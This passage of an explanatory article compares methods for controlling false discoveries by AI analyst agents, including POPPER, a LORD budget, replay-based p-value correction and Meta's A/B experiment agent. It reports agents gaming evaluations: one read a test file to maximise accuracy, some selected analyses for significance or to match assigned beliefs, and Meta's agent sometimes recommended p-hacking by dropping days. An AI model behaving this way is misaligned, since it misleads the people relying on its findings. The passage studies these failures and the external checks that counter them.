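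POPPER sets a high bar for each result because testing can stop at any time. With alpha at 0.1, a single test would need p = 0.0025 to pass by itself. Two tests with p = 0.025 each would just pass together.

POPPER, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave false positives 8% to 10% of the time on data with shuffled columns across three benchmarks. It detected 58% to 64% of the real effects. When Huang and colleagues replaced the e-values with an older method of combining p-values, which assumes that the tests are independent and the stopping point is fixed in advance, the false-positive rate was 17% to 31%.

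The formula is only as reliable as the p-values the agents supply. Each test must also be relevant to the hypothesis, or a real but irrelevant effect will count as support. POPPER has another model screen out irrelevant tests, and without this screening the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 benchmark rose from 8% to 34%. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Haiku 3.5 raised the rate to 78%, under the same formula and alpha. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) cites this jump to argue that developers need to control the risk of ever deploying a version whose error rate exceeds the stated level.

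POPPER's records also show an agent using a cutoff from genetics. It had to test whether DNA variants near one gene are linked to immune traits unusually often. The test description included no cutoff, but the agent kept only links that met the genome-wide threshold of p = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so it seems to have recalled the field's convention unprompted. This is a single example, and the agent used the threshold to filter a catalogue that geneticists had already compiled, not to decide whether its own evidence was enough.

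### A running budget for false discoveries

POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. An AI scientist that tests 2,000 false hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05 will still report about 100 of them as findings. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a program that limits the false discovery rate of the reported findings to 5%.

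The program uses an existing method called LORD, which treats the 0.05 as a budget. In the paper's example, it starts with 0.005, and each discovery adds another 0.045. A fixed schedule spreads each sum over later tests, with 5.35% going to the next test, 1.16% to the one after that, 0.99% to the third, and so on. The p-values below are invented for illustration.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Verdict |
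|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.0025 | Not significant |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.0029 | Not significant |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The first threshold is 5.35% of 0.005. The first test passes, which makes another 0.045 available for later thresholds, so the second threshold is 1.16% of 0.005 plus 5.35% of 0.045, or about 0.0025. If the first test had failed, the second threshold would have been only 0.00006. Thresholds therefore rise after a discovery and fall during a run of failures, when it's more likely that most of the ideas are bad.

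Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true. At a fixed threshold of 0.05, the test detected 64% of the real effects, but 41% of its discoveries were false. With the budget, it detected 29% of the real effects and 1.1% of its discoveries were false, a stricter result than its 5% target required. The budget removed about 89 false positives and lost about 70 real effects, which is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least 0.8 times as bad as a missed effect.

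The program updates the budget whenever the model tests a hypothesis, so the model can't skip the accounting. But the accounting doesn't help if the p-values are wrong. The system originally compared machine-learning models with a common test that treats overlapping data as independent. That test gave three of five proposed improvements p-values below 0.0001, which passed even the budget's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave the same three improvements p-values between 0.13 and 1. Using separate data leaves only a small share for each hypothesis, however, which makes real improvements harder to detect.

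Instructions weren't enough to keep that data separate. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write code that maximised accuracy, and told it to load any test data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the test file, and none could once Sargsyan removed the file from the environment where the code ran. The model could still make its ideas look good by comparing them with a weak baseline, which the budget can't detect.

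### Correcting a p-value after the agent has chosen it

Both systems restrict the agent before it starts. Gunsilius and colleagues, whose agents usually reported a significant result where there was no effect, let the agent explore freely and then correct its p-value. The agent delivers its analysis as a program, and researchers can also run the agent itself again, which they can't do with a human analyst who has already seen the data. The correction has four steps:

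1. Draw many random subsamples of the data.
2. Run the agent's final program on each one, and separate those with a p-value at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
3. Give some subsamples of each kind to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt.
4. Count how often the copies choose the same analysis.

If the copies choose it more often when its p-value is small, the agent was selecting for significance. Write p for the reported p-value, a for the share of copies that choose the analysis on favourable subsamples, and b for the share that choose it on the others. Then

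corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

This estimates how often the p-value would be that small if there were no effect, counting only the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. If a and b are equal, the p-value stays the same.

In one application, GPT-6 Luna received survey data from 46 countries and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank to lead with the most compelling finding. It compared six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest estimate, which linked immigration to lower support for government help for the unemployed. A pro-immigration group would not want that finding, so the agent was probably selecting for significance and not for the client's views. The p-value was 0.0123. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value is 0.030, still below 0.05.

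The correction is usually much larger. In the simulated employment trial, the typical multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Corrected p-value significant |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98% | 5.1% |
| Three real studies with an invented or shuffled treatment | 97% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49% |
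| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 88% |

A test of employment planned in advance would have detected the two real effects 79% and 99% of the time, so a researcher who knows which outcome matters should still specify it beforehand. The correction that gave the 5.1% figure also took 640 extra runs of the agent for each analysis. In 19 of 99 datasets, none of the copies chose the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate and counted the result as not significant.

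It relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately and to select in much the same way on smaller samples. It doesn't cover a researcher who rewrites the prompt after seeing a disappointing result.

Its main advantage is that it assumes very little about agents' behavior, which changes quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment in which agents were assigned a belief for or against immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again tended to report results that matched its assigned belief, but no agent running on the newer Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result that matched its belief. Luna still selected for significance when asked for a compelling finding.

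### What people asked an experiment agent to do

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. The model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code calculates every number in its reports.

Of users' requests, 45% were for results and analysis, mostly simple retrieval. Another 20% were for checks on an experiment's health, and 15% were about what a metric meant. The developers had expected users to want automated decisions.

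Some users wanted a significant result. One asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another wanted a valid reason to remove a date because the experiment would be significant without it. Such prompts occasionally worked. In some sessions (Daley and colleagues don't report how many), the agent itself recommended p-hacking, for example by dropping unfavourable days.

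A four-week experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods. If the change does nothing, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks is significant at 0.05 is 19%, and trying all 22 periods raises it further. This search used to take an analyst hours, but the agent takes seconds.

Meta now audits completed sessions for analyses that search across metrics or time periods for significance, or that exclude data or extend an experiment after seeing the results. Staff may look anywhere when debugging, but Daley and colleagues say the decision to launch should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the team fixed beforehand. The audit can only catch searches it recognises, and it doesn't adjust the p-value, whereas replaying the agent does.

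### Inside or outside the agent

These tools differ in where the threshold sits and in how much they leave to the model.

| Tool | Threshold | What applies it | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-R1 | 0.05 | The trained model | The test, the p-value and the verdict |
| POPPER | Alpha of 0.1 | A formula outside the model | Which consequences to test, and how |
| Sargsyan's program | 5% false discovery rate | A budget outside the model | Which ideas to try, and the baseline |
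| Replay by Gunsilius and colleagues | 0.05 after correction | A formula outside the model | Everything up to the reported analysis |
| Meta's agent | Criteria the team fixed beforehand | The team, with an audit | Which procedures to run |

When the threshold is inside the agent, researchers can only learn its error rate by running the agent on many datasets without an effect, and the answer can change with the prompt. Stating a 5% rule made Liu's forecasting agents far stricter, but two of the three ended up much too strict. When the threshold is in code outside the agent, a researcher can read the intended error rate there and check it against shuffled data. The check still has to cover the whole system and be repeated whenever the model changes, as the jump from 8% to 78% shows. I think the outside threshold is clearly better for any system that reports findings to people who can't inspect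 its work.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the builders of these systems mostly chose familiar ones. POPPER applies an alpha of 0.1 to biology, economics, sociology and engineering. That may be reasonable for a team checking one promising idea, since a false lead means a few more experiments. But if a geneticist ran POPPER on 20,000 genes, of which 100 affect interleukin-2, the rates that Huang and colleagues measured imply that it would find 58 of the 100 and also report about 1,630 genes that don't affect it. Geneticists adopted their strict threshold to avoid this many false positives, and a user who saw only the word "validated" wouldn't know that POPPER had used a much looser one.

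POPPER could reduce the problem by printing its running product next to the verdict. In the ZAP70 example, the product of 30.8 is high enough for an alpha of 0.05, which requires at least 20, but not for 0.01, which requires at least 100.
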